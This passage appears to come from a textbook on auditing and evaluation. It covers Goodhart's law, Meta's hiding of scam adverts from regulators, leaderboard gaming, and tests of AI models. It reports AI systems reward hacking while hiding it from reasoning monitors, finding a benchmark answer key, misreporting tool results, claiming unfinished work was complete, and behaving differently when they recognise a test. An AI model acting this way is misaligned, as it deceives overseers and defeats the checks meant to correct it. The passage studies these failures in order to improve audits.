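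The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Under *Goodhart's law*, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The popular form is a bit too sweeping, because some measures survive as targets for years. How badly a measure fails depends on how easily people can change it without changing anything else.

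### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out when rewarding a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

A small version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let t₁ be the platform's effort on scams that the regulator's searches can find, and t₂ its effort on all the others. Each unit of either kind of effort is worth 3 to the platform anyway, because scams drive users away. The audit adds a reward of *a* for each unit of t₁. The work costs

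½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂

The last term makes each job more expensive when the staff are busy with the other one. The platform chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise (3 + a)t₁ + 3t₂ minus this cost. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

t₁ + ½t₂ = 3 + a

t₂ + ½t₁ = 3

and the solution, for rewards up to 3, is

t₁ = 2 + 4a/3

t₂ = 2 − 2a/3

A larger reward therefore raises measured effort and lowers unmeasured effort by half that amount. Whether the public gains depends on what each kind of effort is worth to it.

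| Reward a | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Public benefit if both are worth 1 per unit | Public benefit if unmeasured effort is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The audit does some good if measured and unmeasured effort are equally valuable. If unmeasured effort is worth more than twice as much as measured effort, the public would be better off with no reward at all. The regulator would see measured effort triple in both cases.

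The full model also includes random error in the measure and an agent who dislikes risk, which are further reasons to keep the reward small. Holmström and Milgrom used the model to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the work well. They also suggested giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A regulator could similarly ask the platform to fund its general anti-scam work separately from its work on regulators' complaints.

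### Meta and the Japanese regulators

In December 2025 Reuters described a real case, drawing on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Interaksyon carries the full article, *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about adverts for fraudulent investments and fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would probably reduce fraud but also cost the company revenue.

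According to the documents, Meta realised that the regulators were testing it by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the adverts on its platforms. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often entered to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. One stated aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such adverts a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort.

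A prominent Japanese legislator then told a local news outlet that fraudulent adverts were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta made the method part of a "general global playbook" and compiled keyword lists for other countries. It also set its systems to rescreen every advert that appeared in a new library search. Searching for different words is therefore a weaker defence, because the new search can itself lead Meta to remove fraudulent adverts from the results.

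Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam adverts from the library was not misleading. He said that Meta takes them off its systems altogether, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50 per cent in the past year.

In the example of the 1,000 adverts, Stone's point about the library would be correct, because 950 is fewer than 1,000. The regulator also needs to know how many scam adverts remain, which depends on the share its searches could reach. Reuters does not report that share for Japan. The real reduction may have been much larger than the example's 5 per cent, because Meta was also cracking down more widely on scam adverts at the time.

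The documents are good evidence that Meta studied how regulators were measuring it and cleaned up what they would see. They come from Meta's own staff, and Stone disputed what the work meant, but not that it took place. They are much weaker evidence of how the clean-up affected Japanese users, and they cannot show that it was the reason Japan did not adopt the rule.

Later events do not settle this either. In August 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026), the Japanese authorities asked Meta, Google, TikTok Japan, X and LINE Yahoo to do more about adverts that impersonate celebrities, and warned that the damage was increasing. The request suggests that the problem had not gone away, but it is weak evidence about Meta's platforms in 2024 because it came two years after the clean-up and covered five companies.

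### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training can produce the same pattern without anyone planning it. Developers train language models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and strengthening whatever behavior earned a high score. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, people can check that reasoning for signs of reward hacking and similar shortcuts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning over the run, while features associated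 with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks had risen by the same 26 per cent as those features, from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46 and the mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported an improvement of about 10 per cent, and someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a much larger one.

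Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring process. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking in the other run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because a model may discover more shortcuts during training anyway. This was also a small run that was not used in any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4.

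Like Google, Anthropic has made this mistake, as Redwood Research describe in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). They warn that such training may lead developers to overlook misbehaviour, or to see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers start their training from the reasoning of earlier ones. Redwood Research also note that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the reasoning, which limits the damage to its conclusions.

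A clean reasoning record is therefore weaker evidence for an auditor if the developer has trained the model to produce one. Auditors can ask whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning, and make their findings conditional on the answer. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### A leaderboard entry tuned to win votes

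Public leaderboards put similar pressure on AI companies. On LMArena, one of the best known, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417 for its Maverick model, enough for second place. Meta had earned this rating with an experimental version optimised for conversation, not the version that people could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

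Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it hadn't falsified anything. LMArena's operators still said that Meta's reading of their rules did not match what they expected of companies, and they updated the rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing only the highest-rated one can inflate a score. If all 27 are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, and a company that publishes it will look better without having improved anything. If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best also brings a real gain, but its rating will still tend to be too high.

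The operators disputed parts of the study, and people still argue about what high scores are worth despite the rule changes. Google introduced Gemini 4 with impressive scores at the end of September 2026. The next day, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported complaints about its performance in real use, which Google rejected. Such a gap does not prove that a company optimised for the tests, because benchmark tasks may differ from what users do with the model. The Llama 4 case is stronger evidence of such optimisation because the site tested both versions in the same way.

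### When improving the score improves the system

Companies might reply that they are supposed to optimise for an audit. A builder who studies the fire code and follows it is using the code as intended, and an audit that changed nobody's behaviour would be a waste of money.

Improving only what the audit measures is fine when the measure is hard to raise without raising the thing measured. The earlier rule that a chatbot must label every answer as machine-generated is an example. If the regulator checks answers drawn at random from real traffic, and the company cannot tell which ones, the easiest way to pass is to label all of them, so optimising for the audit also improves compliance with the rule.

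A regulator can test a proposed measure by comparing the lowest cost of passing with the cost of solving the whole problem. In the advert example, the platform passes by removing 50 scams instead of 1,000, so passing costs a twentieth as much if each removal costs the same. With random checks on the labels, the two costs are almost equal.

The effect of an audit also depends on the kind of repair the platform makes. The two-task model assumed that work on one kind of scam raised the cost of work on the other. If the platform instead builds a better fraud filter, the filter may also catch scams that the regulator's searches would never find. In the model, this makes the last term of the cost negative, and the solution becomes t₁ = 6 + 4a/3 and t₂ = 6 + 2a/3. A reward for the measured task now increases effort on both tasks. Meta's method would look better if its staff used the adverts they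 deleted to improve the company's general filters.

The 50 findable adverts might also cause more than their share of the harm. If they attracted 40 per cent of the views, removing them would prevent about 40 per cent of the exposure to scams. Regulators presumably search for certain celebrities because scammers use their names a lot, so this is quite plausible.

Even so, the regulator loses information, because after the clean-up the search finds nothing whether 950 scams remain or none do. An audit can keep giving a company a reason to improve long after it has stopped informing the people who decide whether further rules are necessary. In Japan that information mattered a great deal, because the government was considering a verification rule at the time.

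Taiwan chose a requirement that was harder to meet in appearance only. Its regulators told Meta to verify all its advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Interaksyon reports that, according to Taiwan's digital ministry, its stricter rules cut investment scam adverts by 96 per cent and impersonation adverts by 94 per cent.

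Verification was probably only partly responsible. Taiwan had also developed an AI system to scan Meta's adverts and opened a portal for complaints, and the ministry was describing the success of its own policy. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29 per cent. That is still a sizeable effect, and it did not depend on which search terms a regulator used.

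### Rotating, private and outcome-based measures

A regulator who suspects that a platform is removing only the scams the audit measures can change the measure for each check. Suppose the regulator has 20 lists of search words, each of which finds a different 50 of the 1,000 scams, and secretly draws one list at random for each check. A platform that has removed the scams found by k of the lists has removed k/20 of all the scams, and passes with probability k/20. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it must remove 950 of them.

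This works only if the company cannot guess the lists. If the regulator rotates among three lists, the company can remove the scams those lists find and always pass, with 85 per cent of the scams still in place. If the searches run on the company's own website, the company can also see each list as soon as the regulator uses it, so the regulator should save the results of the first search and treat a repeat of the same search as weaker evidence.

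A private measure is fixed but kept secret. The regulator could publish the rule against poison-gas instructions with 500 practice questions, and keep another 500 of the same kind private. If the company's chatbot correctly refuses 99 per cent of the practice questions but only 80 per cent of the private ones, the 19-point gap shows how much of its success was specific to the questions it had seen. An honest company can also learn from the published half, which it could not do if the whole test were secret.

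Test questions are no longer secret once they have been sent to a chatbot on the company's own computers. Even if the company learns only the score, it can benefit from luck if it is allowed to submit 27 versions and keep the best, as on the leaderboard. The regulator can limit the number of attempts, require the company to disclose all of them, or retest the winning version on new questions, which would give a score free of the luck that helped select that version.

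An auditor can also submit test cases at the start of the process. For the Reuters series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Horwitz bought adverts in November 2025 that offered a weekly return of 10 per cent. They reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Cleaning up the Ad Library's search results would not have helped Meta in this test, because Horwitz was checking whether its systems would accept a suspicious advert. But he used agencies whose accounts had special protection from removal, so the result does not give the acceptance rate for ordinary advertisers.

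An outcome-based measure counts the harm itself, such as the money people lose to scams. According to the same series, a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 per cent of payment-related scam losses in 2023. A company cannot reduce a figure like this by tidying a search page. But it also has little control over some causes of the losses, such as how active criminals are, and the figures arrive late.

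Some apparent outcomes are also easier to influence than they look. Stone's 50 per cent drop in user reports could mean that there were fewer scams or that users had given up reporting them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudulent messages. That estimate did not cover adverts, but people whose reports about messages are ignored may not bother to report adverts either.

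The number of adverts removed is an even worse measure. MLex's *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures* (2026) reports that the Japanese authorities asked the companies for this number in their August request. A platform that lets in 10,000 scams and removes 9,000 would report more removals than one that lets in 1,000 and removes 900, but would leave ten times as many scams in place. The count also depends on each company's definition of fraud. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff decided that only 23 per cent broke the company's rules.

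An outcome measure can also mislead if it covers only one country. Meta found that when it blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its systems showed their adverts more often to users in other countries. Taiwan's figures would improve even if the worldwide number of victims stayed the same. Meta concluded in one analysis that harmful advertisers would move their activity elsewhere unless verification applied globally.

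Measuring outcomes works for harms that are frequent and tolerable enough to count after they happen. The regulator can't wait for victims before checking the poison-gas rule, so it has to rely on private questions and samples of real traffic, because the company can't prepare for each of these individually. In the advert example, a small random sample would also have shown that the clean-up left most of the scams in place. If the platform carried 100,000 adverts, a sample of 3,000 would have contained 30 scams on average before the clean-up and 28.5 after it.

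## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

Secret questions stop a company from preparing its chatbot for a test, but the chatbot may still recognise the test. The regulator will then see better behaviour than the public does, even if the company is honest. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) describes an early example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, told safety researchers that it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening.

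Recognition can also spoil a test of ability. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed the oddly specific wording of some research questions, guessed that they came from a benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model got round the benchmark with the same skills the benchmark measures.

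For the rule about poison gas, the damage can be put into the earlier arithmetic. Suppose the chatbot recognises a share *a* of the regulator's test questions and never breaks the rule on those. The regulator can then see violations only in the remaining 1 − a, just as if the readers missed the others. After n clean answers, the upper limit on the violation rate is

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − a))

With 3,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.1 per cent if the chatbot recognises none of the tests and 1 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent of them. If it recognises them all, the test sets no limit. The formula assumes that dangerous questions are no easier to recognise than others, which is probably too optimistic.

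### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest method is to search the model's output for statements about testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute used this method on four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another language model then scanned the transcripts for any mention of a test, and people reviewed the passages it flagged.

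Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned in writing first and in 26.5 per cent when it did not. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1 and 12.7 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is little evidence that GPT-5 never suspected a test.

OpenAI also counts *metagaming*, a broader category that covers reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. It includes reasoning about how someone will grade the work, even if the model does not identify the situation as a test.

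Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. This measures whether the model can recognise tests when asked, which it may not do unprompted. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style wording. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

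The two methods give very different answers for the same model. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in such a test in only 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples. The regulator's limit rises by about a third if *a* is 26.8 per cent, and 91-fold if *a* is 98.9 per cent. In the formula, *a* should be the share of tests in which recognition changes the answer, which neither figure measures.

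Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that found such signs in about 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark, 16 per cent of a test involving destructive commands, and under 1 per cent of real conversations. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests much more often than they say so. That seems likely, although the figures come from different tests.

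### Recognising a test and acting on it

None of these measurements shows that a model behaves differently. For that, researchers have to keep the task the same, change the cues that suggest a test, and compare what the model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the result the *evaluation differential*:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often the model shows some behaviour under test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it does so under conditions resembling ordinary use. In an invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the safety limit for real use is 10 per cent, so the model passes. If other evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the estimated rate in real use is 25 per cent, well over the limit.

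An average misbehaviour rate across tests and real use cannot show whether a model behaves differently in the two. If both conditions count equally, the average is 50 per cent for a model that always misbehaves in tests and never in use, and also for a model that misbehaves half the time in both. More runs only make that average more precise, so the auditor has to report the two rates separately.

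Souly and colleagues found that models often mentioned that they might be in a test, did the task anyway and later reasoned as though the situation were real. They found no sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledge that their tests could not rule out a model committing sabotage only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

There is also evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise work in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research suppressed models' reasoning about their own situation, which made covert misbehaviour more common. Adding thoughts about evaluation made it rarer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. Training against scheming had also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement after training may have come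 from that awareness.

### Thirty-seven open models

Most of this evidence concerns a few leading companies' models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked each of 37 fairly small models with downloadable weights to sort 500 conversations into tests and ordinary use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random ordinary conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. People in an earlier study scored 0.819.

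Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, and letting models reason at length gave no reliable gain.

Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising tests was a response to format. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which a test question could look like casual chat, and an ordinary request could look like a benchmark item. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622, and one of the stronger models, a version of Gemma 2, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. This is fairly good news for auditors, who can easily change a test's format. However, classifiers trained on models' internal activity could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart almost perfectly, even after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance.

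To see whether cues in the prompt changed behaviour, the researchers gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in several wordings. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when it insisted that the situation was real. Both sentences may simply have made the models more cautious, so the first drop is not clear evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test.

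The result also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. With a language model as judge, 21 of 140 comparisons between a reworded request and the original showed a significant effect, while a simple keyword search found only one. An auditor with an insensitive grader could therefore wrongly conclude that a model ignores test cues.

Nayan and colleagues then compared their measures across models and found that only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to be less resistant to changes in framing, and this correlation was strong. The other measures were only weakly related, so a single "awareness" score is not a reliable guide to how safely a model will behave in use.

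### Robots that suspect a test

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested newer and larger models on tasks where a wrong decision has physical consequences. Each of the 11 tasks combines a harmless-sounding instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as putting a knife down when the only free space is a child's toy box. Six models faced each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to direct control of a simulated arm. In early versions, models that met the hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt added one or two harmless tasks before the hazard.

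DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed such suspicion. Alt warns that if this holds more widely, tests in simulation will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in use.

The 15-point gap may have another cause, though. Across the models with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19 per cent of episodes where the model gave a single answer, but in 6 per cent of those where it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek's rate of unsafe actions was 2 per cent in chat and 80 per cent in the simulator. Its suspicious episodes therefore probably came mostly from settings where it was safer anyway, which could explain some or all of the gap.

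Models that suspect they are being tested are not always more careful. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash considered refusing to mix two chemicals that together give off a toxic gas, then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. Alt concludes that awareness of being tested did not systematically decide the outcomes.

### More signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), the most recent evidence from a leading company, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that, in some tests, the new model is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the awareness finding harder to interpret, because researchers find many of the signs by reading that reasoning.

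GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that such tests become more misleading over time, so equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but the system card's finding is about test recognition and does not show how much of the score depends on it. OpenAI had already cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

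### Making a test resemble ordinary use

A model that cannot tell a test from ordinary use cannot save its good behaviour for the test. Souly and colleagues distinguish cues in the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results, from cues in the task itself. They rebuilt the working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and gave models ordinary tasks based on their own staff's use of it. The best model told these imitations from real sessions 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

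Models could still identify the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues note that this would not matter if the same tasks were equally common in real use, since the model would be just as suspicious there. But auditors most want to test for dangers in tasks that people rarely or never give a model today, and more dangerous scenarios are harder to make look ordinary.

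### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

Williams and colleagues avoid writing test questions altogether. Their *deployment simulation* works as follows:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model answers the message in an environment that imitates the real service.
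3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers write instructions for a grading model and then freeze them. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

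Freezing the graders prevents the researchers from adjusting the definition of misbehaviour once they know the outcome, but it does not make the graders accurate. A grader that misses half of all cases will miss them in both the forecast and the outcome, so the forecast will still appear accurate.

The study covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million real conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 11 kinds of forbidden content and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

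The simulated conversations gave the model few signs that it was being tested. Its rates on all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. Metagaming, one of the three measures, appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations but in 62 to 76 per cent of samples from the two groups of alignment tests.

This part of the study used only GPT-5.2, which continued conversations it had begun itself. In a real forecast, an older model has written the earlier answers, and a new model might notice that they do not sound like its own. Later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may also notice cues that GPT-5.2 missed.

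### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. These tests exist only for some kinds of forbidden content. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92 per cent) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The usual tests did so in seven (54 per cent).

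Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the six wrong predictions from the usual tests concerned extremist content. Those tests had found no failures of this kind in any model, so they predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

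The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast, and the results did not support them. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did well where rates had moved by a factor of at least 1.5, winning in eight cases out of 11, and badly where they had not, winning in three out of nine. Some examples show both sides, with rates per 100,000 answers:

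| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to doubt as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the best evidence for the method. Misreported tool results became three times as common, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly, while a no-change forecast would have missed it. The 21-fold underestimate mentioned earlier was of calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast a steep fall in this behaviour, so a company relying on it would have thought the problem nearly solved, but the behaviour tripled.

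The researchers believe the environment mismatch behind this error came mostly from using different software to generate the answers. They have since fixed this, but did not show that the fix would have corrected this forecast.

### The rarest problem the audit could find

The automated audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a detection threshold of about 0.003 per cent, which follows from the sample size. The researchers assume that the audit will notice any new kind that appears at least ten times. They allow for up to ten new kinds and accept a 5 per cent chance of missing any of them, or 0.5 per cent for each. A behaviour that appears 20 times in an average sample has about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For a sample of N conversations, the threshold is therefore about

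20/N

For the roughly 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, the threshold is 0.00286 per cent. Those were real conversations, so this threshold applies to the check after release. A simulation before release with 200,000 conversations, about as many as the study took from GPT-5.2, would have a threshold of 0.01 per cent.

The rule of three would give a limit of 3/N, nearly seven times lower, but it applies when a single case is enough to raise the alarm. An audit for misbehaviour that nobody has described yet probably needs several examples. The assumption that ten are enough has little evidence behind it, because the researchers could try the audit on only one new misbehaviour. In that retrospective test, the audit found calculator hacking in simulated answers from GPT-5.1.

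If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, a misbehaviour that occurs in just under 0.00286 per cent of them could happen almost 29,000 times a day. The poison-gas violations in the earlier example occur once in a million answers, so a sample of 700,000 would contain 0.7 of them on average. Reaching the threshold for a failure that rare would take 20 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of risk-weighted sampling for such failures.

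### Uses that the simulation cannot reach

More conversations would not help with requests that nobody has made yet, because a new model's abilities attract new uses and the old conversations contain only what people asked of its predecessor. The researchers warn that their results do not show that the method can cope with a sudden jump in a model's abilities. The method also generates only one answer per conversation, so it does not test what happens when someone who wants forbidden instructions is refused and tries something else.

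Long tasks with tools are difficult for a different reason. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems, and letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses.

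A judging model then saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had no extra help. When the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only access to networks, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected if the judge were guessing. OpenAI has since used simulated coding traffic to forecast the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. But the researchers could use only sessions for which they had the complete code, and the original session helps less when the new model's actions differ greatly from those in it.

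The main study left out business accounts and the other traffic mentioned earlier. Even if its forecasts are accurate for the public, they provide little evidence of how the chatbot will behave at a hospital that connects it to its own records.

Outside auditors rarely have a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, and 63.9 per cent of the time they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. Such forecasts are useful to a regulator who has nothing better, as long as the provider is honest. A strategic provider can also download WildChat and train its model to behave well on those conversations.

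## What a certificate covers and when it stops being true

A hospital that wants to buy the chatbot has neither the conversations nor the staff to simulate a deployment, so it will probably ask the company for a certificate. Suppose a testing firm has certified that, on 1 March 2026, version 3.2 of the company's patient assistant met a named standard for telling English-speaking adults about their appointments and medicines. The certificate is genuine and is valid for four years, but the hospital wants to know whether the assistant its patients will use this afternoon gives safe answers.

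The certificate supports that conclusion only while every part of it matches the hospital's situation. The table shows how each part can stop matching while the certificate stays valid, meaning it has not expired and nobody has withdrawn it.

| Part | Entry in the example | What could make the hospital's conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The patient assistant, including its filter | The hospital connects to the underlying model directly, without the filter |
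| Version | 3.2 | The company moves all its customers to 3.3 |
| Scope | Adults, in English, on appointments and medicines | Nurses start asking it about doses for children |
| Standard | The 2025 edition | Users discover a way round the filter that the 2025 tests did not include |
| Date | 1 March 2026 | A medicine is withdrawn from sale in May, and the assistant still recommends it |
| Assessor | An accredited testing firm | The firm never carried out some of the tests |
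| Validity condition | Hospital staff review urgent messages | The hospital cuts the review to save money |

The company causes only some of these failures. The hospital causes three, and in the case of the withdrawn medicine, neither the software nor its use has changed.

The scope of a certificate is easy to overlook because an AI system can do well at one task and badly at another that looks similar. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 position paper, cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks. But on one complex problem beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution. Similarly, an assistant that explains appointment letters well may be poor at calculating doses, so a certificate for explaining letters is no evidence of how well it calculates doses.

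The paper concludes that permission should be granted for a use in a particular domain, not for a model in general. It proposes recording whether each of six safeguards is present, such as monitoring and a procedure for withdrawing permission, and blocking the deployment if any required one is missing. An average score would hide a missing safeguard, since a deployment with five of the six would still score 83 per cent.

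If the hospital's certificate covers version 3.2 but the hospital is running 3.3, thorough tests of 3.2 cannot make up for the mismatch. But version 3.3 may only correct a spelling mistake, in which case the hospital would gain nothing by rejecting it because the version changed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want assessors to list the conditions under which a certificate remains valid, so that readers can tell which changes matter.

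### Products and management systems

The hospital's certificate describes a *product*. In ordinary product certification, an assessor examines one unit and the manufacturer commits to making the rest the same. This works well for kettles, because a factory can keep making the kettle that was tested for years. Copies of a software version are also identical, but the company can replace them all with a different version overnight.

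A *management-system certificate* describes how an organisation works. The main international management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Certificates usually last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

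ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate of harmful answers. If a certified company's chatbot gives somebody instructions for making poison gas, the company has not necessarily breached the standard. It would breach the standard if it never assessed such risks, or if it learned of the incident and did nothing.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The company has released several generations of Claude models since then, and a new model does not by itself end a certificate of this kind. That is reasonable, because the certificate covers the company's procedures, which may be the same for every model. But a hospital cannot infer from the certificate that any particular model is safe.

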